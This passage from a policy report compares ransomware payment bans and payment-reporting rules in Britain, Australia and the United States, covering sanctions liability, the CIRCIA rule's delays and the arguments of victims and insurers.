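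Respondents were almost evenly divided on exceptions to the ban, with 43% in favour and 40% against. Those in favour mostly wanted them for threats to life, critical services or national security. Most respondents (62%) wanted the ban to cover suppliers, while 27% did not. Some respondents warned in written submissions that hospitals and power companies have so many suppliers that covering them all could amount to an economy-wide ban. A quarter of survey respondents wanted an economy-wide ban.

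People at industry events also asked who would be liable if a bank processed an illegal ransom payment. As a partial answer, the Home Office intended to give every victim who followed the notification procedure proof that they had done so, which they could show to whoever was handling the payment. A rule on payments to AI agents would raise the same problem, because a bank can refuse forbidden payments only if it can tell them apart from permitted ones.

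### What changed by December 2026

In July 2025, the government said it would keep developing all three proposals. Some members of Parliament wanted it to move faster. That October, a backbench bill proposed 72-hour reporting for companies with a turnover above £25 million and for those responsible for critical infrastructure, according to Westminster Brief. In April 2026, ministers still described the measures as under development.

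The December announcement kept the ban and weakened the other two proposals.

| Measure | Proposed in January 2025 | Announced in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on paying | Public sector and regulated infrastructure operators | Public sector and infrastructure operators |
| Ransoms paid by other victims | Victims tell the government before paying, and officials may block the payment | Victims tell the government after paying |
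| Reports of attacks | Every victim, or those above a threshold, reports within 72 hours and again within 28 days | Medium and large organisations report within 72 hours of discovering the attack and again after 28 days |

Victims outside the ban would have 24 hours after paying to notify the government, according to CircleID's *UK Proposes Ransomware Payment Ban for Public Services and Critical Infrastructure*. Zorz (2026), in *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs*, cites a BBC report that the ban will also cover demands from gangs that only steal data. The ban should do less harm to victims of these gangs, since they gain so little by paying to keep the data private.

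The government has not explained why it dropped prior notification. Neither the announcement nor Security Minister Dan Jarvis's written statement to Parliament mentioned the scheme, as Martin pointed out, although the government had committed the year before to developing it. The Cabinet Office also did not say why smaller firms will not have to report attacks, though officials had originally hoped to make every victim do so.

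Without prior notification, officials lose their chance to stop a payment. Paying a gang under sanctions is already illegal in Britain, but the authorities did not open their first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions until 2026. Under the new plan, they could learn about such a payment a day after it was made. Victims would also decide whether to pay without the official advice that the earlier scheme guaranteed.

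Late notice can still help the authorities trace and freeze the money, as it did in the Canadian insurance case. A victim who reports within 24 hours gives them a better chance than one who never reports.

The reporting duty will miss many small victims at a time when some gangs are turning to smaller companies. The Cabinet Office says it will encourage those firms to report voluntarily, as more than 300 businesses did in the past year. That is a low number compared with the 511 reports of ransomware incidents that Britain's data protection regulator received in the second quarter of 2023 alone, according to the Home Office. The two figures cover different years and kinds of report, but they suggest that most victims report only when they have to.

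A threshold should do less harm to after-the-fact reporting than it would have done to prior notification. Gangs have good reason to avoid victims whose payments officials might block, but much less reason to avoid those who must file a report afterwards, unless the reports lead to many more arrests or seizures.

### What is still undecided

The government has not announced when the ban will start, and its scope is unclear. Communications is one of the 13 critical sectors, but CircleID notes that it is still undecided which internet providers, cloud companies and data centres the ban will cover. The Cabinet Office's announcement did not mention suppliers.

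Organisations that break the ban will face sanctions including fines, according to the BBC report that Zorz cites. It is unknown how large the fines will be or whether executives could also face prosecution. The size matters because a company losing millions of pounds a day could treat a small fine as an addition to the ransom. In the 2025 survey, which let respondents choose both civil and criminal penalties, 44% thought civil penalties were appropriate and 31% thought criminal penalties were.

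It is also uncertain whether anyone will be exempt. Jarvis said in December 2025 that the ban would have "national security exemptions", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Ransomware Payment Ban to Come with Exemptions, Security Minster Say*. A year later, the Cabinet Office described the ban on infrastructure operators as "outright". If the exemptions survive, they could reward the worst attacks, because a power company might be allowed to pay only gangs that threatened national security.

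The size threshold for reporting is clearer because Jarvis's statement uses the definitions in the Companies Act 2006, which sorts companies by turnover, assets and number of staff. However, accounts of the statement differ on whether small firms must report ransom payments to the government. CircleID describes the 24-hour rule as covering any organisation outside the ban, but Martin writes that the new regime applies only to medium and large ones. If small firms are exempt from both duties, the government will still not know how much money they send to gangs.

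The hardest question is how organisations under the ban would recover if they had no technical means of restoring their systems without the attackers' key. Ellie Ludlam, a cyber risk specialist at the law firm Pinsent Masons, raised this problem in 2025, and the government has not yet answered publicly. Respondents to the consultation had asked for help with this, and 79% said tailored support after an attack would make it easier to comply with the ban. Many also wanted money to replace old computer systems.

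The main funding announced alongside the ban was £90 million, which the Cabinet Office promised to help small and medium-sized businesses use the National Cyber Security Centre's services to defend against and respond to attacks. Most of those businesses will still be free to pay ransoms. The money could protect them if gangs target them instead of hospitals, but it will not restore a hospital's records. The Budget had already set aside £154 million for Britain's cyber defences, including £60 million for a national "Cyber Shield" that uses AI agents. Some of this may help public bodies prevent attacks, but the Cabinet Office named no fund for those that lose their systems and are banned from paying.

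### An unpublished list

The government's case for the ban depends on gangs knowing about it. In its consultation, the Home Office wrote that one of the most effective ways to prevent attacks was to make sure that gangs "know they will make no money". It described the ban as a public and binding commitment and expected criminals to be "critically aware" of it. It cited data from the LockBit investigation as confirmation that criminals find attacks unattractive when they do not lead to payment, but it gave no figures.

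Yet the government will not publish a full list of the infrastructure operators that the ban covers. It will tell each operator privately "for security reasons", according to a BBC report that Martin quotes. Martin asked how the ban would deter attackers who could not tell whether a victim was barred from paying, but a government spokesperson did not respond.

The secrecy matters less for some victims than for others. A gang that has heard of the ban will know that councils, state schools and NHS hospitals are banned from paying. It can guess nearly as easily that the ban covers a large electricity network. It is harder to tell whether the ban covers private companies at the edges of the critical sectors, such as a data centre operator, a food distributor or a small water company.

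For those companies, the attacker's profit formula implies that secrecy spreads the ban's protection across the whole sector instead of concentrating it on the barred firms. If only a small share of the sector is barred, the ban will then deter very few attacks.

Secrecy also makes negotiations harder to predict. A company barred from paying will presumably tell the gang so, but one that is free to pay can say the same thing to get a lower price. Since gangs cannot check a list, they may assume that both are bluffing and keep up the pressure. A barred company could then suffer a longer attack than if its status were public. Some gangs might learn the company's status, but only after breaking in, if the files they steal include the government's letter telling the company that it is critical infrastructure.

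Banks, insurers and ransom negotiators could face a similar difficulty. Unless the government shares the list with them in confidence, they will have to trust a client that says it is allowed to pay. A client desperate enough to break the law might well lie to its bank. In July 2025 the Home Office was still discussing liability with the finance industry, and it has since dropped the scheme that would have given victims official proof to show.

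### Attackers who do not choose their victims

Even a published list might not change much. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, held a workshop in early 2025 with 38 participants, mostly senior industry staff, including security chiefs, incident responders, insurers and lawyers. Zorz reports that some of them thought the ban was unlikely to reduce attacks significantly, because most attackers are opportunists who do not specifically target Britain.

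They also argued that the ban would barely affect gangs' income. It would probably reduce the number of payments, but British organisations are probably less than a tenth of the world's ransomware victims. Suppose that Britain has 9% of all victims, that the ban covers a fifth of them, and that those covered would otherwise have paid as much as victims elsewhere. If they all obeyed the ban, gangs would lose 1.8% of their income, or about $15 million of the $820 million that Chainalysis traced in 2025, which is too little to make any gang give up ransomware.

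The government can accept this and still defend the ban. The ban only has to make British hospitals a worse prospect than other targets, even if ransomware stays profitable worldwide. Even an opportunistic gang that bought access to a network for a few hundred dollars soon finds out who owns it, and must then decide whether to spend days stealing files and encrypting machines. If the owner is an NHS trust that is barred from paying, the gang may drop the attack and move on to another network.

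How often this would happen is unknown. Gangs would have to believe that the ban will hold, and they would have to check who the victim is before doing the damage. The Home Office cited research showing that criminals can also sell stolen data or use it for fraud, and Ludlam asked whether gangs would find other ways to profit from victims who are banned from paying. Some criminals would still have reason to steal patient records, though they would have less reason to shut the hospital down as well.

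The new reports should help show whether gangs that stop attacking hospitals attack private British companies instead, but only if the government starts collecting them before the ban takes effect, so that it has earlier figures for comparison. The reports would mostly cover medium and large companies, so a shift towards the smallest ones could still go largely unnoticed.

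## Australia's duty to report payments after they are made

Australia has required larger firms to report ransom payments since 30 May 2025, under Part 3 of its Cyber Security Act 2024. The Act does not stop them from paying. The scheme, which resembles the after-the-fact reporting that Britain announced in December 2026, has already produced some figures.

### What a firm has to report

The duty covers businesses that operate in Australia and have an annual turnover of at least A$3 million. It also covers critical infrastructure operators of any size that already have to report cyber incidents under an older law. The threshold is proportionally lower for a business that traded for only part of the last financial year, according to the Department of Home Affairs factsheet *Mandatory ransomware and cyber extortion payment reporting is active*. For example, a business that opened 73 days before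 the year ended would have to report a ransom payment if its turnover in that time reached A$600,000.

A payment is anything of value given to the extorter, including gifts and services. A firm that refuses to pay does not have to report under this duty.

Suppose that on a Monday ransomware encrypts the order and payroll systems of a furniture maker in Adelaide with a turnover of A$8 million. The gang demands A$200,000 in bitcoin. Part 3 does not require the firm to do anything at this point. At 3 p.m. on Thursday, its negotiator pays A$120,000 and tells the firm straight away. The firm now has 72 hours, until 3 p.m. on Sunday, to fill in a form on the website of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency. If the negotiator had not told the firm until Friday, the 72 hours would have started then.

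On the form, the firm must state when the attack happened, how it affected the firm and its customers, what malware the gang used and which weaknesses it exploited. The firm must also state how much the gang demanded, how much it received and in what form, and briefly describe the negotiations. It only has to give details that it knows or could find out with a reasonable search.

The Department of Home Affairs, which enforces the duty, may pass the report to the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who leads the government's response to major attacks. The coordinator may pass it on to an intelligence agency. None of them may use it to investigate or punish the firm for failings such as poor protection of customers' data, and courts generally cannot admit it as evidence against the firm. There are exceptions for royal commissions, coroners' inquiries and prosecutions over false statements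 in the report. The protection covers only the report itself, so a privacy regulator could still use its own powers to get the same facts from the firm.

A companion list of questions and answers from the Department of Home Affairs covers attacks on suppliers. If hackers break into a foreign software supplier and then extort the furniture maker, the furniture maker must report what it pays. It does not have to report a ransom the supplier pays for its own files if the attack never affects the furniture maker.

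### Why the government chose reporting

The government made its case in the Department of Home Affairs' official impact analysis, *Mandatory Ransomware Payment Reporting* (2024). The analysis gives no reason for rejecting a ban because a ban was not one of the options it compared. The government had already set out its plan for a "no-fault, no-liability" reporting duty in its November 2023 cyber security strategy, so the main remaining question was what form the duty should take.

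The analysis suggests why a ban would have been hard to justify at the time. Officials did not know how many Australian firms were attacked or how many paid. In the surveys they collected, the share of businesses that would pay ranged from 20% to 75%. Without better information, the government could not have predicted how many victims a ban would hurt, or told afterwards whether it had worked.

The reports could eventually help the government argue for a ban, since the factsheet lists future laws against ransomware among the reasons for collecting them. But in early 2026, ASD was still only advising victims not to pay.

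The department compared four options. The last two rows assume the A$3 million threshold that it eventually chose.

| Option | Payment reports expected per year | Demand reports expected per year | Cost to business over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the existing rules | No estimate | No estimate | No new cost |
| Encourage voluntary reports | 202 | 605 | A$17.8 million |
| Require reports of payments (chosen) | 242 | None required | A$47.8 million |
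| Require reports of demands and payments | 242 | 726 | A$49.6 million |

It is not obvious from these forecasts that the government chose the best option. A voluntary campaign was forecast to bring in almost as many reports of payments, plus hundreds of reports of demands, for much less money. But the voluntary figures look optimistic, because the department complained that firms made too little use of the existing voluntary channels.

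Almost all the cost of the chosen option comes from firms that will never pay a ransom. The department assumed that each of the 170,349 businesses covered would spend A$276.80 of staff time reading the guidance, writing a procedure and telling colleagues about it. Reporting a payment would take three hours and cost about A$256. Many firms have probably never read the guidance. If so, the true cost is lower, but fewer firms know they have to report.

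Requiring firms to report demands as well would have added only about A$1.9 million in costs over ten years. The department still thought the extra information did not justify the cost. It argued that firms would have to file these reports during a crisis, often on top of reports to other regulators, and that it could not estimate the cost of this burden.

The department received more than 130 written submissions on its wider package of cyber security laws. Many firms objected to reporting the same attack to several regulators. Some warned that a long form would discourage victims from reporting early, and others said fear of regulators already kept them from coming forward. Business groups questioned how much the government could learn about ransomware from reports by the 1.7% of firms above the A$10 million threshold first proposed. In about 60% of the submissions that discussed the duty,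 respondents wanted a lower threshold, partly because criminals might otherwise turn to smaller firms. The department cut the threshold to A$3 million, which covers about 6.6% of businesses but roughly half of all business turnover.

### The first eight months

At least 75 businesses reported paying ransoms in the first eight months, between seven and 13 each month, according to iTnews' *Australia's big end of town is paying ransomware groups* (2026). Critical infrastructure operators filed another 19 reports, for a total of 94. The figures don't include the amounts paid, because the Act restricts what the government may do with information about individual payments.

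The department had forecast 242 payments a year, or about 161 in eight months, so firms reported fewer than three-fifths as many as it expected. But the forecast was little more than a guess. The department started from the 450 to 500 ransomware reports that ASD received voluntarily each year, then assumed that the true number of attacks was three times as high and that a third of victims paid. These two assumptions cancel out, so its estimate of 484 payments a year is the number of voluntary reports. It then attributed half of those payments to firms above the threshold.

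The shortfall could mean that fewer firms paid than the department expected, or that many paid and did not report it. Firms that did not report in 2025 ran little risk of a penalty, because the department had promised to focus on education until the end of that year and to act only against egregious breaches. In January 2026, it moved to a stricter phase, in which firms that fail to report can be fined up to A$19,800.

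Enforcement may still be gentle. *Australia Trends and Developments* (Miralis, Dennis and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of a legal guide, describes Australian cyber regulators as leaning towards education and cooperation despite their public turn towards enforcement. The impact analysis had proposed sending reminders and formal letters first, and fining only firms that persistently failed to comply. Unreported payments are also hard to detect, since neither the victim nor the gang usually wants them known.

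### What the reports are good for

Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that governments should first work out which decisions they want incident reports to inform. Those decisions determine how soon a report must arrive and what it must contain. Payment reporting could serve at least four purposes, which call for different rules.

| Purpose | Decision that the reports should inform | What this requires |
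|---|---|---|
| Statistics | Whether to change the law | Comparable counts of victims who pay and victims who refuse |
| Intelligence | Whom to warn and which gangs to pursue | Technical details, as early as possible |
| Help to victims | What advice or assistance to offer | Notice before the victim pays |
| Pressure not to pay | The victim's own choice | A consequence that the victim wants to avoid |

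The Australian scheme produces better statistics than the surveys did, because it counts actual payments and covers every firm above the threshold. But it does not count refusals. If 1,000 of the covered firms received ransom demands in those eight months, 94 payments would mean that about 9% paid. If only 200 did, the share would be 47%, which would support a very different policy.

ASD's own caseload cannot fill the gap, because many of the firms that paid presumably did not ask ASD for help. The agency responded to 138 ransomware incidents in the year to June 2025, according to TechNadu's *Australian Cyber Threat Report*, while firms would report about 141 payments a year at the rate of the first eight months.

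There is also no comparable count from before May 2025, so the figures cannot show whether the duty changed how often firms pay. Even a trend over the next few years will be hard to interpret, because the department expects reports to rise as more firms learn about the duty, and that rise could hide a fall in actual payments. The count will also exclude smaller firms, which the department assumed make half of all payments.

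If Australia had required firms to report ransom demands, it could have counted refusals, at least among firms that obeyed the rule. Britain plans to collect reports of attacks, which should let it calculate a payment rate, something Australia cannot do.

The reports are probably more useful as intelligence, since one report can reveal a weakness that a gang is exploiting in many other firms. But they may arrive late. If an attack takes a week from intrusion to payment, a firm that uses its full 72 hours will report ten days after the gang got in.

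ASD sent more than 4,400 notifications of possible malicious activity in the year to June 2026, almost 80% more than the year before, according to its summary of its annual threat report. Martin (2026), in *Australia’s spies are sharing intelligence with hacking targets*, describes one alert to 340 organisations about flaws in the web hosting software cPanel, which led to more than 60 confirmed incidents. The increase in notifications does not show that payment reports helped, because more than half of ASD's individual warnings drew on previously secret material and the agency has many other sources.

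Other firms benefit only if the government tells them what it has learned, as Kang (2025) pointed out in *Mandatory ransomware reporting* the day before the duty took effect. In the impact analysis, industry was promised anonymised findings every quarter. But most of the payment figures that iTnews published came from a freedom of information request by the security firm Secolve.

The scheme does less to help the victim who files the report, because the report comes too late for officials to advise on whether to pay. The Act still allows officials to use the report to help the furniture maker clean up its systems.

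The impact analysis listed contact between victims and the authorities as another potential benefit of reporting. It cited an IBM survey in which responding to an attack cost 9.6% less when law enforcement was involved, and the attack took 33 fewer days to identify and contain. But firms that call the police may also be better prepared in other ways. Any benefit would be greatest if firms made contact before paying, which the Australian duty leaves voluntary.

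The reporting duty puts very little pressure on firms not to pay. Filing the report costs the furniture maker about A$256 in staff time, compared with a ransom of A$120,000. The maximum fine applies only to firms that hide a payment, and it is only about 2% of the A$1.03 million average ransom in a 2023 survey of Australian businesses that the department cites. Some directors may dislike having to tell an intelligence agency that they paid criminals, but they know the report will stay confidential.

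The government could increase the pressure by publishing the names of firms that pay. But firms would then have a much stronger reason to hide their payments, and the government would lose much of the information that the reporting duty was meant to provide.

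## Why the United States restricts ransom payments without banning them

In the United States, a private company can generally pay a ransom without breaking federal law unless the money goes to someone under US sanctions. Paying a sanctioned recipient is illegal even if the company doesn't know who the recipient is, and victims rarely do. Britain's planned ban depends instead on who is paying.

### Sanctions and strict liability

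The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury office that enforces sanctions, keeps a list of people and organisations that Americans may not do business with. Several ransomware criminals are on it. OFAC added two Iranians linked to the SamSam ransomware in 2018, and North Korea's Lazarus Group and the Russian group Evil Corp in 2019. Americans also may not send money to places under a full embargo, such as Iran.

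These rules carry strict liability, so OFAC can fine payers who did not know, and had no reason to know, that the payee was under sanctions, according to its *Updated Advisory on Potential Sanctions Risks for Facilitating Ransomware Payments* (2021). Duress is no defence, according to JD Supra's *Paying or Facilitating Payment of Ransomware Demands*. A payment that looks lawful when it is made can also be a violation if someone later discovers a link to a sanctioned group, as Ropes & Gray's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2020) noted about an earlier version of the advisory.

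The Canadian insurance case came close to this. Investigators attribute BitPaymer, the ransomware used in that attack, to Evil Corp, which OFAC sanctioned in December 2019, soon after the attack. An American insurer that paid the same ransom a few months later could have broken the law, even if nobody had yet connected the attack to Evil Corp.

The rule also covers intermediaries. OFAC warns that insurers, banks and firms that help victims respond to attacks may be liable for ransoms they help to pay. Foreign firms may also be liable if they cause an American firm to break sanctions, for example by sending a ransom through an American bank.

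Strict liability probably puts more pressure on intermediaries than on victims. The law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a large payment. Suppose a victim plans to pay $400,000 and thinks there is a 5% chance that the payee is under sanctions. Even if OFAC discovered every violation and imposed the maximum fine each time, the expected fine would be $40,000, a tenth of the ransom. A hospital that cannot treat patients would hardly be deterred by that. But a negotiator who handled 100 such ransoms a year could expect five violations, and so would have good reason to turn away doubtful cases.

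If a ransom payment breaks sanctions, OFAC treats the victim's prompt, complete and voluntary report to law enforcement as a significant mitigating factor. It also gives credit for cooperating with investigators and for earlier precautions such as keeping offline backups. Victims who do these things are more likely to receive a private letter than a public fine. Because the letters are private, outsiders cannot tell how many ransoms have broken sanctions or how often OFAC chooses not to penalize the payer.

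The American rule is close to a ban for a victim who knows that the payee is under sanctions. The victim can apply to OFAC for a licence to pay, but OFAC presumes that it will refuse.

### Payers who cannot identify the payee

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Combating Ransomware* (2021), members of the Ransomware Task Force who had worked with the sanctions rules said that it was hard to identify a payee before the attackers' deadline, and that OFAC lacked the resources to answer victims' questions in time. They asked the Treasury to explain how much checking was enough, how long a licence would take and whether OFAC would consider the harm to people who depended on the victim, such as a hospital's patients. OFAC's 2021 advisory encourages firms to run compliance programmes, but it sets no minimum checks that would protect a payer and no timetable for licences.

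A victim can compare the attackers' wallet address with those on OFAC's list, which has included two SamSam addresses since 2018. But attackers can easily create a new address for each victim. The victim may be able to tell from the ransom note and the malicious software which gang's tools the attackers used, but the affiliate who leased those tools could be under sanctions even if the gang is not. A sanctioned group also has a strong reason to use software that nobody associates with it.

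A rule against paying unidentified AI agents could impose strict liability. This would give customers a reason to check whom they were dealing with, but let them decide how much checking was worthwhile. However, checks that are affordable for one large ransom could easily cost more than a $5 translation bought online. Many customers would probably ignore the risk, and cautious firms might refuse to deal with any seller they did not already know.

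### The federal government considers a ban

Every working group in the Ransomware Task Force raised the question of a ban in 2021, but members could not agree. Besides the argument about attackers' profits, supporters of a ban pointed out that ransoms also fund crimes such as human trafficking and terrorism. Opponents argued that attacks involve so little effort and risk that gangs would continue them to test whether victims and governments would hold firm. They expected gangs to concentrate on hospitals, local governments and other providers of essential services. They also warned that victims who paid in secret could face further extortion.

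The Task Force did agree on some weaker measures. It wanted governments to make victims compare the costs of paying and refusing before they paid. It also wanted victims to report a payment before making it, partly so authorities could ask cryptocurrency exchanges to freeze the money. Britain proposed a similar requirement in 2025 and then dropped it.

Anne Neuberger, then the White House's senior cyber security official, initially thought a ban was a good idea but changed her mind in 2021 after meetings with companies and outside experts, including members of the Task Force, according to CyberScoop's *A US official explains why the White House decided not to ban*. They persuaded her that too few organisations could withstand an attack, so a ban would drive payments underground and deprive the government of information it needed to disrupt the gangs. In September 2022, she said officials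 had decided against an outright ban, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

By May 2023, the White House was considering a ban again, this time with waivers. If an attack was blocking critical services, the victim could have paid after notifying the government and getting permission. Security analysts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive disagreed about the idea. Brett Callow of Emsisoft thought the government had to limit when victims could pay, because fewer payments would mean less ransomware. Allan Liska of Recorded Future expected victims to hide attacks so thoroughly that officials might wrongly conclude that ransomware had disappeared.

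The United States did not adopt a ban. Jen Easterly, then director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said in 2024 that she did not expect one for practical reasons, according to The Record's *‘I don’t see it happening’*. That August, Neuberger told the DEF CON hacker conference that the government had decided to "take a pause" on a ban, as McKay (2024) reported. She gave the example of a hospital that could recover faster by paying $5 million. DEF CON's co-founder, Jeff Moss, suggested on the same stage that the government could start with federal agencies and add critical industries later.

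The concern that a ban would drive payments underground depends on how much victims tell the government now. Many already pay without telling anyone, so a ban would not reduce what the government learns from them. But some victims do call the FBI, and OFAC's leniency gives them a reason to. Under a general ban, a victim who intended to pay would have to avoid the agencies that might help it recover or trace the money.

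### An international pledge that covers only national governments

In November 2023, 46 countries and Interpol issued the *CRI joint statement on ransomware payments* through the Counter Ransomware Initiative, a group that the United States had started. They agreed that institutions under their national governments' authority "should not pay" ransoms. They strongly discouraged everyone else from paying but did not promise to stop them. In the United States, the pledge applies only to the federal government, not to states, cities or private companies, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

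Even national governments kept some freedom to pay. David Koh, the Singaporean official who helped lead the negotiations, said "It's not a prohibition" at an event transcribed in CSIS's *A Discussion of the 2023 Counter Ransomware Initiative with DNSA Anne Neuberger* (2023). He had been stunned at a meeting in Belfast to hear that New Zealand's government had announced it would not pay ransoms. When he asked about it, he found that New Zealand and Singapore had the same policy of opposing payment but leaving room for exceptional cases. New Zealand had announced the refusal and put the exceptions in a footnote, while Singapore began with the exceptions. Koh's team then spent about six months persuading other countries to follow New Zealand's example.

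So the pledge changed what governments said more than what they would do in an emergency. It could still deter some attackers if they believed it. But the exceptions are public, and under them the gangs that can do the most damage have the most hope of being paid.

The members also planned a shared blacklist of wallets, using data the US Treasury promised to provide, according to the White House's *International Counter Ransomware Initiative 2023 Joint Statement* (2023). The blacklist should help exchanges block known criminals, but it will miss newly created wallets. The initiative still exists, but its October 2026 meeting in Singapore attracted little attention, and Pérez-Alonso (2026), in *Is the Counter Ransomware Initiative Keeping Up With Ransomware?*, questioned whether it had enough momentum.

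### Sixteen conditions for a ban

The Ransomware Task Force's co-chairs tried in April 2024 to set out what would have to happen before a ban made sense. Daniel and colleagues listed 16 milestones, which fall into four groups:

- **Preparation:** set a national standard for ransomware defences, require basic security from critical infrastructure operators and local governments, and give grants to those that meet the standard.
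- **Deterrence:** form international partnerships to pursue the criminals and coordinate government action against them.
- **Disruption:** make cryptocurrency exchanges obey existing laws, and regularly seize gangs' money and equipment.
- **Response:** create a fund to help victims recover, require them to report attacks and weigh the alternatives before paying, and stop companies from deducting ransoms from their taxes.

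The co-chairs thought that even a determined government would need several years. They suggested that the United States might already be able to ban payments under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, one of the laws that authorize its sanctions. If so, the president would not have to wait for Congress. But they preferred a new law, which would be harder to reverse and would send attackers a stronger signal.

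Their roadmap may have made a ban less likely. Most of the milestones would reduce ransomware by themselves, so a government would have less need for a ban once it had met them all, and until then it could say that a ban was too early. The co-chairs gave few steps more than two years, but more than two years later some important ones remain unfinished. For example, they allowed six to twelve months for mandatory incident reporting, which is still not in force across critical infrastructure.

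Money for victims is also uncertain. Congress authorised a Cyber Response and Recovery Fund in 2021, but in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a spending bill that would have moved all the fund's money into CISA's ordinary budget, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Ransomware Task Force at 5 Years* (2026). The progress report also described limits on ransom payments as "underdeveloped".

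### The Trump administration's approach

The Trump administration does not appear to have taken a public position on a ban on ransom payments. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the administration promised to simplify regulation and reduce the burden on companies, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A new prohibition on private firms would therefore be surprising.

The administration has instead emphasised going after the criminals. In August 2026, it decided to let vetted American companies help pursue cybercriminals abroad under federal direction (Robles, 2026, *Trump admin empowers private US firms to go after transnational cybercriminals*). The following month, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, argued that this would help deter cybercrime (Geller, 2026, *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*). In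 the attacker's profit formula, this policy works by raising the cost of an attack, and a payment ban by lowering the chance of getting paid.

In the strategy, the administration also dropped a 2023 proposal to make cloud companies verify their customers' identities. The proposal aimed to stop hackers from renting servers, but similar checks could help identify who is renting computing power for an AI agent. A payment cut-off that relied on cloud companies would need such a requirement.

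### State laws on public bodies

At least three states restrict ransom payments by public bodies. None of the three laws covers private companies.

| State | Who must obey | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina (2022) | State agencies, the state university, cities, counties, public schools and community colleges | They may not pay, or communicate with, attackers who encrypt data and offer to decrypt it for a ransom. |
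| Florida (2022) | State agencies, counties and municipalities | They may not pay or otherwise comply with a ransom demand. |
| Ohio (2025) | Counties, townships, cities and other local public bodies | They may pay only if their governing body passes a resolution or ordinance explaining why payment is in the public body's best interest. |

North Carolina's law bars officials from talking to attackers as well as paying them, so a town cannot bargain for time or ask for proof that the gang has a working key. But the law covers only attackers who encrypt data, so it may not apply to gangs that only steal files and threaten to publish them. Florida's law covers both kinds of demand.

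Ohio lets local politicians decide whether to pay but makes them defend the decision in public. This may discourage payments that voters would dislike. It also undermines paying to keep an attack quiet, since the public vote would reveal it. The county that paid Kairos $1 million in June 2025, apparently Union County in Ohio, did so a few months before the law took effect. Under the new rule, its commissioners would have had to formally approve the payment before the gang's Friday deadline.

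Jen Ellis, a co-chair of the Task Force, doubted that isolated state bans would do much to reduce ransomware, according to Government Technology's *Banning Ransomware Payments Brings New Challenges*. Such bans do keep taxpayers' money away from criminals, which a state may consider enough reason to adopt one.

### The delayed federal reporting rule

Congress did agree on mandatory reporting. In March 2022, after the Colonial Pipeline attack and other serious incidents, it passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Critical infrastructure organisations will have to tell CISA about major cyber incidents within 72 hours. They will have to report ransom payments within 24 hours of paying, two days less than Australian firms have. As in Australia, the payment report will come too late for officials to advise the company on whether to pay.

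The duties do not apply until CISA issues a final rule, which is already more than a year late.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | The Act became law. |
| April 2024 | CISA published a proposed rule. |
| October 2025 | CISA missed the legal deadline for the final rule. |
| May 2026 | CISA missed its next target date. |
| June 2026 | CISA held public meetings to hear more objections. |
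| 1 October 2026 | The final rule went to the White House for review. |
| 10 November 2026 | The review was still pending. |

A shutdown at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, contributed to the delay, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The proposal had also drawn hundreds of comments, and many commenters asked CISA to make it narrower and less burdensome.

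In 16 sectors, the proposed rule would cover every organisation too big to count as a small business, and some smaller ones such as hospitals. About 316,000 organisations would have to comply, according to an estimate quoted in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026). At the June meetings, many participants wanted CISA to drop the size test and cover only organisations that met sector-specific criteria, according to *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026).

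Participants also complained about what they would have to report. Several said the definition of a reportable incident was so broad that CISA would receive huge numbers of trivial reports. An incident could qualify even if it affected only systems unrelated to critical infrastructure. Others warned that reports describing organisations' defences and unrepaired weaknesses would be dangerous if hackers obtained them.

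Another concern was duplication because, for example, hospitals already report data breaches under health privacy law and listed companies must disclose serious incidents to investors. The Act excuses an organisation from reporting to CISA if it sends another federal agency substantially similar information in a similar time, but CISA had not named any existing requirement that would qualify. Cairncross said in September that officials had given "a lot of attention" to fitting the rule with existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

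The objections that Fein and colleagues describe are mainly about incident reports, apart from the dispute over who must report. But Congress put the duties to report incidents and ransom payments in the same Act, and CISA is implementing both through the same rule, so arguments over incident reporting have also delayed ransom reporting. Australia's separate duty to report ransom payments took effect about six months after its parliament passed it.

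To enforce the rule, CISA will be able to subpoena organisations that fail to report and refer them to the Justice Department, and federal contractors could lose government work. In return for reporting, the government will keep reports out of freedom of information releases and will not use them as evidence in enforcement actions, although, as in Australia, this protection does not cover the underlying facts. An organisation that answers only after a subpoena loses the protection for its answers, which gives it a reason to report on time.

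The White House can take up to 90 days to review a rule, so it has until about the end of December 2026 to decide on this one. It has often cleared final rules within a few weeks, according to the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, but by 10 November this review had lasted almost six weeks. At that point, only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

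Without these reports, the government has to estimate how much victims pay. Neuberger said in 2023 that American organisations had paid $1.3 billion in ransoms in the year to mid-2023. Industry estimates put the worldwide total for 2023 at a little over $1 billion. The figures cover different periods, but if victims in other countries paid anything close to a proportionate share, at least one figure must be badly wrong.

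## What victims and insurers object to, and the replies

Most opponents of a ban accept that ransom payments fund more crime, but they expect a ban to hurt victims immediately and reduce attacks only later, if at all. Insurers also have a stake because many reimburse ransoms.

### Taking away the last resort

The Investment Association (2025) and four other financial trade bodies told the Home Office that paying a ransom can be "essential to avoid large-scale operational disruptions". If a large bank could not restore its systems, customers might be unable to pay their rent or buy food, and the trouble could spread through financial markets. Edward Lewis, who runs the cybersecurity consultancy CyXcel, told TechInformed that an organisation without a proper contingency plan could go out of business if it could not pay.

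This objection is most convincing when the victim has no usable backups, its shutdown hurts other people every day and the gang has a working key. Gangs usually have one. *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge* (MacColl, Sullivan and colleagues, 2023), a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), cites Coveware as reporting in 2021 that 99% of its clients received a key after paying.

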